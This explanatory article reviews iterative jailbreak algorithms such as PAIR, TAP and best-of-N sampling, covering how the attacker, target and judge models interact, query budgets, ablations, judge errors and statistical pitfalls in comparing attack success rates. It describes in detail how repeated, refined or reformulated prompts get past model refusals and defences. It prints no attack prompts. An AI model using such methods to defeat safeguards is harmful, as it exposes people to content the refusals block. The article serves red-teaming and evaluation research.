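# Search strategy and attacker prompt in iterative jailbreak algorithms: what drives success

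## How an iterative jailbreak algorithm works

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as a direct prompting attack, meaning the attacker is the model's user. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working.

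An iterative jailbreak algorithm automates the search for jailbreak prompts. An attacker model writes a prompt, a target model answers it, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to write a better prompt. Companies and researchers run these algorithms for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The algorithms often succeed, but it is hard to tell why. The search itself may be the reason, since more attempts give more chances to succeed. But the attacker also works from detailed instructions, and some models are better at writing jailbreak prompts than others.

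Two algorithms from 2023, PAIR and TAP, set the pattern for iterative jailbreaks. Before them, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, which is slow, or computed them, which usually requires access to the target model's weights. The best-known computed attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), tunes a string of characters that tends to look like gibberish. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR and ran GCG as a baseline with 256,000 queries per request, which took about two and a half hours on average. PAIR needed at most a few dozen queries and about five minutes.

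### Black-box access and the three roles

PAIR and TAP need only black-box access, meaning the attacker can send text to the target and read its replies. NIST puts this at one end of a scale, with white-box access, which is full knowledge of the system including its weights, at the other. Some services also return the probabilities of individual words or let the user change how randomly the model picks them, but PAIR and TAP don't need these features. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can therefore run them against it, even if the company keeps the weights secret.

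An iterative jailbreak algorithm uses an attacker model to write and revise prompts, a target model to answer them, and a judge to score whether each answer counts as a success. The judge is usually a language model too, but a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases can serve as a crude substitute. In their survey *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) find the same loop in several other systems, including AutoDAN-Turbo and RedAgent.

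One model can fill two of these roles. In Chao and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the attacker was Vicuna-13B-v1.5, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4. Both were also among the seven targets, so Vicuna attacked a copy of itself and GPT-4 graded attacks on GPT-4.

Formally, the algorithm looks for a prompt P such that

JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P).

R is the target's reply, and q_T(P) is the probability distribution over replies that the target T produces when it receives P. The judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Because the reply is drawn at random, the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Chao and colleagues set the target's temperature, the parameter that governs this randomness, to zero, so an attacker gains almost nothing by resending an old prompt and has to change the wording to make progress.

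### One round of PAIR

PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. As a harmless stand-in for a harmful request, suppose a publisher has trained a chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and PAIR has to get the chatbot to reveal it.

Before the first round, the program gives the attacker model its instructions, called the attacker system prompt. They state the request, describe the task and some general tactics, show worked examples and specify an output format with two fields. In the first field, the attacker assesses its last attempt and notes what to change. This field is meant to make the attacker reason before it writes, a technique called chain of thought. In the second field, the attacker writes the new prompt, and the program sends only this field to the target.

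The target then receives only the new prompt, with no record of earlier attempts, so a chatbot that has already refused twice processes the third prompt as if it were the first. The attacker, by design, receives the whole history of its own attempts, or the most recent part once the history grows too long for the model's input. Purpura and colleagues use this difference to distinguish iterative attacks such as PAIR from attacks that hold a conversation with the target and exploit what was said in earlier turns.

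The judge then reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score from 1, for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, to 10, for a full and detailed violation. Only a 10 counts as a jailbreak in the experiment. If the chatbot discusses the novel's suspects at length but never names the culprit, the judge might give a 5, which counts as a failure just as a 1 does.

A score of 5 is still useful to the attacker. Unless the score is 10, the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the attacker's history and starts the next round. With this history, the attacker can build on an approach that produced a partial answer rather than one that produced a flat refusal. The loop ends at the first 10 or after K rounds, where K is the depth of the search.

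### Streams and the query budget

A single run of this loop can go stale. The attacker may settle on an unpromising idea in its first prompt and spend the remaining rounds polishing it. PAIR therefore runs N copies of the loop, called streams, each starting from an empty history. The streams share nothing while they run. Each round costs one query to the target, so the query budget for one request is at most

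N × K.

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR with 20 streams (N) of depth 3 (K), which makes 60 queries. They chose shallow streams because successes against their test target clustered in the first two rounds. The 60 queries could also be split into 3 streams of depth 20. PAIR becomes best-of-N sampling when K = 1, because the attacker makes N independent attempts and learns from none of them, and it becomes one long chain of revisions when N = 1.

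Parallel streams help only if they differ. They all start with the same instructions and an empty history, so a deterministic attacker would write the same first prompt in every stream. The attacker therefore runs at a temperature of one, while the target runs at zero. The first prompts can still be very similar, which was one of the complaints that led to TAP.

Researchers usually measure success by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which at least one attempt within the budget succeeds. A success on the 59th query counts the same as one on the first. An ASR therefore means little unless the budget is also reported, since a few more attempts can raise it but never lower it.

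The query budget is a maximum, and most runs stay well below it because they stop at the first success. PAIR's successful attacks on GPT-4 took 16.6 queries on average. The budget excludes calls to the attacker model and the judge, which also cost money.

### TAP: the same loop as a tree

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) kept PAIR's loop but organized the search as a tree. Its algorithm, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), grows a tree in which each node holds one prompt and the history that led to it. The root holds the bare request and an empty history. Each round has four steps.

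1. Branch. From each leaf of the tree, the attacker model writes b alternative revisions. The number b is the branching factor.
2. Discard what is off topic. An evaluator model checks whether each new prompt still asks for the same information as the original request, and the program deletes those that do not.
3. Query and score. The program sends each remaining prompt to the target, and the evaluator, now acting as judge, scores the reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
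4. Keep the best w. If more than w leaves remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores and deletes the others. The number w is the width.

In the detective novel example with b = 4, the attacker might write four prompts, one of which asks about a different book. The evaluator discards that prompt before it uses a query, and the other three go to the chatbot. The algorithm adds each reply only to the history of its own leaf, so the tree can explore several unrelated ideas at once.

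In TAP, removing off-topic prompts reduces the number of queries to the target but requires an extra evaluator call for every prompt the attacker writes. Pruning by score determines which ideas are developed further, so the difference between a 3 and a 4 can permanently end a line of attack. This gives the judge more influence than in PAIR, where the attacker can use or ignore an intermediate score.

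The bound on queries follows from these numbers. At most w leaves enter a round and each produces at most b prompts, so a round costs at most w × b queries. Over a depth of d rounds that makes

w × b × d.

Mehrotra and colleagues used a width of 10, a branching factor of 4 and a depth of 10, which multiply to 400 queries. The actual maximum is 340 because the tree starts from a single root, so TAP can send only 4 prompts in the first round and 16 in the second, then 40 in each of the remaining eight. TAP used far fewer on average, 28.8 against GPT-4 and 116.2 against Claude 3 Opus. Early success partly explains these low averages, but it cannot explain why TAP averaged only 66.4 queries against Llama-2, which it failed to break on 96% of requests. Presumably the off-topic filter had removed most of the attacker's prompts.

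PAIR is a special case of this procedure. With b set to 1 and both kinds of pruning turned off, the tree is a single chain of revisions, which is one PAIR stream. PAIR's recommended setup runs N of these streams independently.

Both algorithms are now historical starting points. In each, an ordinary program controls when to revise, how many branches to open and what to discard. Attackers in 2026 are often agents that direct their own search. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that calls its target as a tool and can branch over variants within a single run. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites the attack program itself. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), reasoning models received one set of instructions and handled the planning and the conversation themselves.

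### The parts, and why they change together

The older designs remain useful because their parts are easy to see. An experimenter can in principle change any one of the seven parts without changing the others. The table gives the settings each paper reports for its own algorithm, and the last row gives the resulting cap on queries.

| Part | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | 20 | 1 tree |
| Depth | 3 | 10 |
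| Branching factor | 1 | 4 |
| Pruning | none | off-topic prompts, then all but the 10 best by score |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Attacker system prompt | PAIR's own | the same |
| Attacker model | Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | the same |
| Nominal cap on queries to the target | 60 | 400 |

The first four parts make up the search. The attacker system prompt and the attacker model are separate from it. The judge is part of both the search and the measurement, because its score guides the attack and determines whether it has worked.

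Mehrotra and colleagues report that TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 test requests against GPT-4, and PAIR on 60%. The comparison is careful by the standards of the field, since the last three parts are the same for both algorithms. However, all four parts of the search differ, and so does the cap. The 30-point gap reflects all these differences together, and the two success rates can't show how much of it comes from branching, pruning or greater depth. Separating those effects takes an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part at a time. The same paper includes one for branching and one for off-topic pruning.

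Most comparisons are less controlled. A team that publishes a new algorithm often also writes new attacker instructions, uses a newer attacker model, and adopts whichever judge is popular at the time. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they make it impossible to tell from the success rates whether the new search would have beaten the old one with the same model and instructions.

Even a deliberate change to one part of an algorithm can also change another. When Chao and colleagues replaced Vicuna with GPT-3.5 as PAIR's attacker, they lost some control over the attacker's output format, because their method of enforcing it works only on open models. Any effect on PAIR's success rate may therefore have come partly from badly formed output rather than from the attacker's skill at persuasion. A similar problem arose when Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 as TAP's judge with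 Llama Guard, a small model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Their Llama Guard version of TAP does not check for off-topic prompts, so the change also removed the first kind of pruning.

The query budget also ties the search settings together, because with a fixed number of queries, deeper streams mean fewer streams. If an experimenter raises the depth without reducing the number of streams, the algorithm makes more attempts, which raises the success rate whether or not the extra depth helps.

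Finally, the target can change while everything else stays the same. Mehrotra and colleagues reran PAIR for their comparison and found jailbreaks for 86% of 50 requests against Google's PaLM-2, where Chao and colleagues had found them for 72% of the same requests. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that chance, or changes to the target or judge models, could explain the difference. This 14-point gap is as large as many of the improvements reported for new algorithms.

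## How to tell which part of an attack is responsible

An ablation shows what one part of an attack contributes only if nothing else differs between the two versions. Both versions have to attack the same target model with the same settings, test requests and query budget, and the same judge has to score the replies. The test also needs enough requests to distinguish a real difference from chance.

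The query budget is often the hardest of these to hold constant, because removing part of a search usually removes queries too. TAP without branching is a single chain of at most ten queries. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ran their non-branching version 40 times on each request and counted the request as a success if any run succeeded. This raised the version's maximum to 400 queries per request, the same as TAP's nominal limit.

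Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the budget can matter. They ran two attacks on Vicuna-7B with 50 requests. Rewriting, which repeatedly rephrases the request, succeeded on 64% of requests with five streams of up to five rounds each. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fixed science-fiction template, succeeded on 32% with one reply per request. When they allowed each attack at most five replies, the ranking reversed, with DeepInception rising to 66% and rewriting falling to 16%. The drop for rewriting could be due to fewer replies or fewer starting points, because it also went from five streams to one.

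Researchers don't always count the budget in the same unit either. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks under one setup and found that a "step" meant a round of optimization in GCG but a query to the target in TAP. They used one change to the prompt as the common unit and allowed 50 changes per request. GCG didn't fit this scheme, so they allowed it 500 rounds of optimization.

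Changing one part of an attack sometimes unavoidably changes another. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, built an attack that converses with the target in fixed phases. It first probes what the target refuses, and later recasts the request as legitimate work. They kept the targets, requests and judges the same and stopped the attack after different phases. It succeeded on 29% of requests when it stopped after the probing phase, and on 98% when it could go on to recast the request. But later phases also add turns of conversation, so the result can't separate the effect of the new tactics from that of the extra turns.

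### When the parts interact

Suppose a researcher tests two kinds of search with two attacker system prompts and gets these invented success rates.

| | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 10% | 50% |
| Elaborate search | 30% | 90% |

The main effect of a part is its average effect across the settings of the other part. Elaborate search adds 20 points with the plain prompt and 40 with the detailed one, so its main effect is 30 points. The detailed prompt adds 40 points with simple search and 60 with elaborate search, so its main effect is 50 points.

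Two parts interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. Here elaborate search adds 20 points more with the detailed prompt than with the plain one, so the interaction is 20 points.

Because the search and the prompt interact, the share of the success due to search depends on which one the researcher upgrades first. Together, the two upgrades raise the success rate by 80 points. If the researcher upgrades the search first, the search accounts for 20 of those points, or a quarter. If the researcher upgrades the prompt first, the search accounts for 40, or half. Neither order is more correct. Averaging the two shares gives 37.5%, but this is only a convention for dividing up the 20 points that neither upgrade produces alone.

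An ablation that starts from the full attack and removes one part at a time can also mislead. In the example, removing the elaborate search lowers the success rate by 40 points, and removing the detailed prompt lowers it by 60. These losses add up to 100 points, which is more than the gain from adding both parts. The researcher would not notice the discrepancy because this design never tests the attack with both parts removed. Mehrotra and colleagues' ablation of TAP has this form, and only a few experiments test all four combinations of search and prompt.

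Interactions like this are to be expected, even if an elaborate search does nothing more than try again. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a plain prompt works 1% of the time and a detailed prompt 5% of the time. Going from one attempt to 20 adds 17 points to the success rate with the plain prompt (from 1% to 18%) and 59 points with the detailed one (from 5% to 64%). With an easy target the pattern reverses, because a prompt that already works 90% of the time leaves at most 10 points for any search to add. An ablation on an easy target can therefore make a good search look useless.

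### Differences due to chance

A success rate measured on 50 requests would come out differently on another 50. The standard error gives the typical size of this variation. For a success rate p on n requests, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If an attack succeeds on 50% of 50 requests, the standard error is about 7 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is about 14, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Comparing two such attacks adds uncertainty because both rates vary. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so a gap needs to be close to 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 100 requests per attack, the gap still needs to be about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, a researcher would need nearly 400 requests per attack.

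By this measure, TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4, 90% to 60%, is more than three and a half standard errors, which is too large to attribute to the choice of requests. The 14-point gap between the two measurements of PAIR on PaLM-2 is less than two standard errors, so chance alone could account for it.

Researchers can learn more from the same requests by comparing the attacks request by request, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for evaluations in general. Suppose attack A succeeds on 25 of 50 requests and attack B on 32. If B succeeded wherever A did and on seven more requests, all seven disagreements favour B. Two equally good attacks would produce a split that lopsided only once in 64 tests. If B instead succeeded on 15 requests where A failed, and failed on eight where A succeeded, equally good attacks would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The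 success rates alone can't distinguish these cases because they are the same in both. Repeating the runs and averaging the results also helps when there are few requests. In controlled experiments, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

Repeated runs are useful because the attacker model also behaves randomly. Shen and colleagues ran their full attack three times with identical settings on the same 42 combinations of target and request. By their stricter measure, which counts only complete and usable answers, the attack succeeded on 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6% of the combinations, a range of about 12 points.

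The 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, in which Chao and colleagues used 100 requests and a newer attacker model, Mixtral, has a similar discrepancy. Two of its ablations include what appears to be the same standard version of PAIR attacking Vicuna, but the success rate is 88% in the first and 93% in the second. This five-point difference is nearly as large as one of the effects in the second ablation, a drop of six points.

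Error bars, where papers report them, may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Studies also differ in how they count queries. Chao and colleagues average over successful requests only, and report 16.6 queries for PAIR on GPT-4. Mehrotra and colleagues average over all requests, including those on which the attack used up its budget and failed, and report 28.8 for TAP. When they reran PAIR and counted its failures too, it averaged 39.6 queries, which is more than TAP even though PAIR's original figure was lower.

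Averaging query counts over successful attacks alone can make a resistant model look easy to break. In the 2024 revision, PAIR had 30 streams of depth 3, so it could send up to 90 queries per request. Its successful attacks took an average of 13.7 queries against Claude Instant 1.2 and 23.7 against GPT-4, but it broke the Claude model on only 3% of requests, compared with 48% for GPT-4. The Claude average covers only three requests, which happened to be easy.

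A PAIR run that fails uses its whole budget, so it is simple to convert one average into the other. If s is the success rate, q the average over successes and B the budget, the average over all requests is

s × q + (1 − s) × B.

This gives about 88 queries per request for the Claude model and 58 for GPT-4. Dividing by the success rate gives the average number of queries per jailbreak found, about 2,900 for the Claude model and 120 for GPT-4. The conversion doesn't work for TAP because pruning can leave its failed runs well short of the query budget.

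Mehrotra and colleagues included failures in their average so that it predicts how many queries the attack will use on new requests. An average over successes alone is still useful for deciding how deep a stream should go, but it favours a search that stops early on hard requests when two searches are compared for efficiency.

### Judge errors add up

A judge sometimes mistakes a harmless reply for a jailbreak. Because a request counts as jailbroken after a single success, every further query adds another chance of this error. If the judge marks a fraction f of failed replies as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K, the same formula as for real successes in repeated attempts.

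If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed replies as successes, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 18% of requests after 20 queries each, and on 60% after 90. A researcher who lengthened the search from 20 to 90 queries would therefore see the success rate rise by 42 points without any real jailbreaks.

An error rate of 1% is optimistic compared with published results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. Even the most accurate judge counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes in one set and 3.9% in the other. Chao and colleagues found rates from 4% to 23% for an earlier group of six judges, and the one with the lowest rate missed three quarters of the real jailbreaks.

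Assuming that a judge's errors are independent and equally likely on every reply overstates the risk of false successes. Mehrotra and colleagues put the false-positive rate of their GPT-4 judge at 13%. If that rate applied to every reply, PAIR's 60 queries would produce a false success on nearly every request. Against Llama-2, PAIR used all 60 queries on each of 50 requests, and GPT-4 did not give any of the 3,000 replies a 10, the score that counts as a success. Presumably most were flat refusals, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The errors must be concentrated on borderline replies, so the risk depends on how many of those a search collects. An attacker that builds on partial answers probably collects more of them than an attacker that keeps starting afresh.

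Nguyen and colleagues' results show that repeating a request can add both real and false successes. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times, unchanged and with no jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 answers per request, a rule that looks for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, a trained classifier on 80% of them, and a language model with a detailed scoring guide on 50%. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Repetition alone therefore overcame many of the model's refusals, but more than half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase rule were probably false. Some were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request.

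A judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge several times and counting a jailbreak only if every verdict agrees. If a borderline reply passes half the time, requiring three passes lets it through one time in eight. Repetition doesn't help with errors that the judge makes consistently, which need a different judge or a person. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the replies by hand, TAP still beat PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, but by 18 points instead of the 40 measured with GPT-4 as the judge.

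### Which comparisons hold up

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that many comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) are invalid because the rates measure different things. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the threat model: what counts as a success, which requests the attacker might make, and what the attacker can do, including how often it can try. Two studies with different threat models estimate different probabilities, even if both report an ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, which would be unfair however many patients were included.

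Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success on 89% of requests for its own method and 31% for GCG. Huang's method leaves the request unchanged and varies how the target generates its reply. It drew eight replies under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the best of the 392. GCG got one reply per request. A request that works 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, using the different strings it produces as it runs.

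They also tested repetition alone by sending each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study to Llama-2-7B 50 times, unchanged, at a temperature of 2, which makes the replies very random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The judges in the two experiments were not identical, and many services don't let users set such a high temperature. Still, the result is a strong reason to include a baseline that simply repeats the request as many times as the attack is allowed to try.

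Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison sound. The success rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and they must estimate them accurately. Using the same judge for both attacks doesn't guarantee accuracy. For a single attempt per request, if α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose two targets each give in to half of all requests. On replies from the first, the judge recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly passes 16% of failures. On replies from the second, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

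The same thing can happen with two attacks on one target if the judge misclassifies the replies to one of them. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of eight attacks, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong had the highest success rate under the refusal-phrase rule (96%) but the lowest under the language-model judge (2.7%). Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

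Ablations within a single study are the comparisons most likely to survive this critique. The threat model stays the same if both versions of the attack get the same requests and the same number of attempts. The judge is also more likely to make similar errors on both versions because their prompts are usually similar, but researchers still need to check this by hand. Comparing PAIR's fluent prompts with GCG's gibberish is riskier because gibberish can produce unusual replies. In either case, a large gap is safer to trust than a small one, since differences in judge error alone produced a 14-point gap in the example above.

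Success rates from different papers rarely meet these conditions. Shen and colleagues decline to rank their attack against earlier ones because they had not rerun those attacks with their own judges. Rerunning both attacks is the most reliable way to compare them. If the original researchers recorded every query and reply, others can instead apply one judge to both sets of records and compare the success rates after the same number of queries. This comparison is only useful if both attacks also used the same target and requests.

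## Parallel attempts and repeated refinement

An attacker with 60 queries could run anything from 60 streams with no revision to one stream revised 59 times. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues looked for the best split, using Mixtral to attack Vicuna. They let streams run for up to 12 rounds and found that most successes came at the first or second query of a stream, with each further round adding less. With streams of more than 50 rounds, the success rate dropped because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Extra rounds alone can't lower a success rate, so these runs presumably had fewer streams. The team settled on 30 streams of depth 3 and used that setting against all seven targets.

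This pattern suggests that much of PAIR's success came from resampling, meaning that the attacker succeeded by making more attempts without improving them. A success at the first query cannot be due to refinement, because the attacker has not yet seen a reply. At the second query, the attacker may have learned from the first reply, or it may just have been luckier. The experiment would have needed a version in which the attacker tried again without feedback to distinguish these explanations.

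Vicuna is also a poor target for this test. PAIR jailbroke it on 88% of requests, after ten queries on average, which leaves little room for refinement to help. Refinement might matter more on harder targets, such as GPT-4 or Llama-2. A different attacker model might also make better use of the target's replies than Mixtral did.

### When requests differ in difficulty

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, applies to one request at a time. Some requests are much harder than others, so the ASR after n attempts is an average over requests, each with its own single-attempt probability p_i:

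ASR@n = average of [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

Suppose the chance of success on a single attempt, p, is 20% for half of the requests and 1% for the other half, which averages to 10.5%. The table compares this mixture with a set of requests that all have p = 10.5%.

| Attempts per request | Half at 20%, half at 1% | All at 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 49% | 67% |
| 90 | 80% | nearly 100% |

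After ten attempts, the attack has broken 89% of the easy requests but only 10% of the hard ones, so most of its later queries go to hard requests. Breaking 95% of all requests takes about 230 attempts with the mixture, compared with about 27 with the uniform set.

The mixture of easy and hard requests also changes how to read PAIR's ablation. An unchanged attack's chance of breaking a still-unbroken request on the next attempt falls from 10.5% at the start to 3% by the eleventh attempt, because the easy requests have already been broken. Diminishing returns therefore don't prove that refinement fails, since even an attack whose prompts slowly improve could show them.

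A better test compares a revised prompt with a fresh first prompt on the same request. Let r_k be the chance that round k of a stream succeeds after the earlier rounds have failed. If an attacker divides B queries into independent streams of depth K, the chance that all of them fail is

[(1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_K)]^(B/K).

Suppose a first prompt works 5% of the time, each of the first two revisions 8% and every later one 2%. With 12 queries, the chance of success is 46% for 12 streams of depth 1, 55% for six streams of depth 2, 58% for four streams of depth 3 and 33% for one stream of depth 12. In this example refinement helps for only two rounds, and the best depth is the one Chao and colleagues chose. The formula assumes that the streams are independent. If they tend to open with similar prompts, a problem the TAP paper describes, extra streams raise the chance of success by less than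 the formula predicts.

### The power law in best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) measured how often repetition alone succeeds. A program makes small random changes to the text of a request, such as its capitalization, and sends up to 10,000 versions. It has no attacker model and does not use the results of earlier attempts. Over 159 requests, the attack succeeded on 89% with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 0.6% for one unaltered request and 41% for 100 altered versions.

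For most models the results followed a power law,

−log(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. When the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut it in half.

The average chance of failure falls much more slowly than the chance of failure on a single request. If each attempt at a request has a probability p = 1% of success, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cuts the chance of failure from 37% to 0.004%. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the same jailbreak data to confirm that the chance of failure falls exponentially on each request. The average falls more slowly because a few requests have extremely small values of p, and these account for a growing share of the remaining failures. They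 proved that a power law with exponent b appears only if the distribution of p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. When b is below 1, requests are concentrated close to p = 0. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an ASR that rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of requests with p near zero, since the attack broke the model on every request within the budget.

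There is also direct evidence that some requests are harder than others. For each model, Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

A researcher who knows how difficulty varies across requests can forecast the success of a large attack from a small one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that p follows a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has a parameter α that controls how many requests have p close to zero. When attempts increase from n to N, the share of requests on which the attack has never succeeded shrinks by a factor of about (n/N)^α. With α = 0.4, an attack that has failed on half of the requests after 100 attempts would still be failing on about 20% after 1,000.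 Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100, were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law, arguing that b rises slowly as attempts accumulate because very small values of p are rarer than a power law requires. This would fit Hughes and colleagues' forecasts, which were too low for the models with the highest final success rates. However, Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt rather than to the prompt's text.

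Biroli's model does not cover PAIR because the model requires independent attempts, and each revised prompt in PAIR depends on the ones before it. The best-of-N curve is still a useful baseline. If refinement helps, PAIR should succeed more often than the same number of independent first prompts from its attacker.

### New prompts or repeated replies

An attacker who starts afresh can write a new prompt or resend an old one. Suppose half of all possible prompts work 20% of the time on a given request and the rest never work. If the attacker sends ten different prompts chosen at random, at least one succeeds 65% of the time. Sending one random prompt ten times succeeds only 45% of the time, because half the time that prompt can't work. For the same number of queries, new prompts chosen at random never do worse on average than repeats of one.

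Hughes and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With 500 attempts, their altered prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the unchanged request on three leading models. But chance also played a large part. When they sent successful prompts again, only about 30% of the new replies were harmful.

Resending a prompt can still be a good use of computation, since a new prompt may take a lot of computation to produce. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran five attacks, including PAIR, on four open models, then drew many replies to the prompts the attacks had produced along the way. With total computation fixed, moving some of it from improving prompts to drawing replies raised the success rate by up to 37 points. They also found that many of the optimization methods had little effect on how harmful the replies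 were. The 37-point gain is measured against a low baseline, though, of one reply to the final prompt. Some of the five attacks, such as GCG, also use far more computation on each prompt than PAIR does, so they have more to gain from the change.

Repeating a prompt achieves little if it has almost no chance of working. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, compared two ways to use 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. The first sends 100 versions with random surface changes, as Hughes and colleagues did. The second recasts the request in a different form and sends the resulting prompt 100 times, relying on randomness in the target's responses. "Depth" in the title refers to this change of form, not to rounds of revision. All three targets used SAGE, a defence that prompts the model to assess each request before answering it.

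| Target with SAGE | Surface changes, 100 attempts | New form, 1 attempt | New form, 100 attempts | New form, 100 attempts, usable detail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 4.7% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 1.8% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 0.2% | 15% | 1% |

The last column counts only requests that got at least one reply with operationally useful specifics. The 67% comes from a slightly faulty version of the prompt, and two reruns with a corrected version gave 61% and 59%.

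Zhang and colleagues describe the combined result as 9 to 68 times the sum of its ingredients, but the formula for repeated attempts makes this less surprising. The new form gave each attempt a small chance of success, and repetition raised the chance that at least one attempt would succeed. If every request had the average single-attempt chance, 100 attempts would succeed on 99% of requests for Llama, 83% for Qwen and 20% for Gemma. The measured rates are lower, as expected when requests differ in difficulty.

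Without SAGE, the two attacks had much more similar success rates after 100 attempts. On Llama, the new form reached 95% and the surface changes 89%. On a single attempt, however, the new form worked about 50% of the time and the surface changes 11%, so success rates after many attempts can hide a big difference between prompts.

On Llama, Zhang and colleagues also changed the form and the amount of variation separately. Against SAGE, using the new form with variation held constant raised the number of broken requests from 7 to 67. Against a separate classifier that screens incoming requests, increasing variation with the form held constant raised the number from 13 to 57. This difference probably arises because SAGE's verdict is part of the target's own random output, so resending the same prompt can produce a different verdict. A classifier that gives the same verdict every time will block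 a resent prompt again, so only a different prompt could get through.

The experiment also shows why a low failure rate per attempt can mislead. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a classifier 95.6%, but after 100 attempts per request, SAGE had failed on 12 requests and the classifier on 10.

### Refinement against independent attempts

The most direct test compares refinement with independent attempts using the same number of queries. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) allowed ten queries for each of 200 requests and repeated the experiment ten times on nine open models. For refinement, they ran PAIR as a single stream, with Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker. The independent attempts ignored all earlier replies and each used one of eight known jailbreak templates, chosen at random.

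Neither approach was consistently better. PAIR had the higher success rate on three models, by up to 12 points, and the templates had the higher rate on four, by up to 11. They tied on the other two. PAIR needed more computation because the attacker model has to write every revision. To succeed on half the requests, it used 1.2 to 2.8 times as much computation as the templates on eight models, and on the ninth it never reached half.

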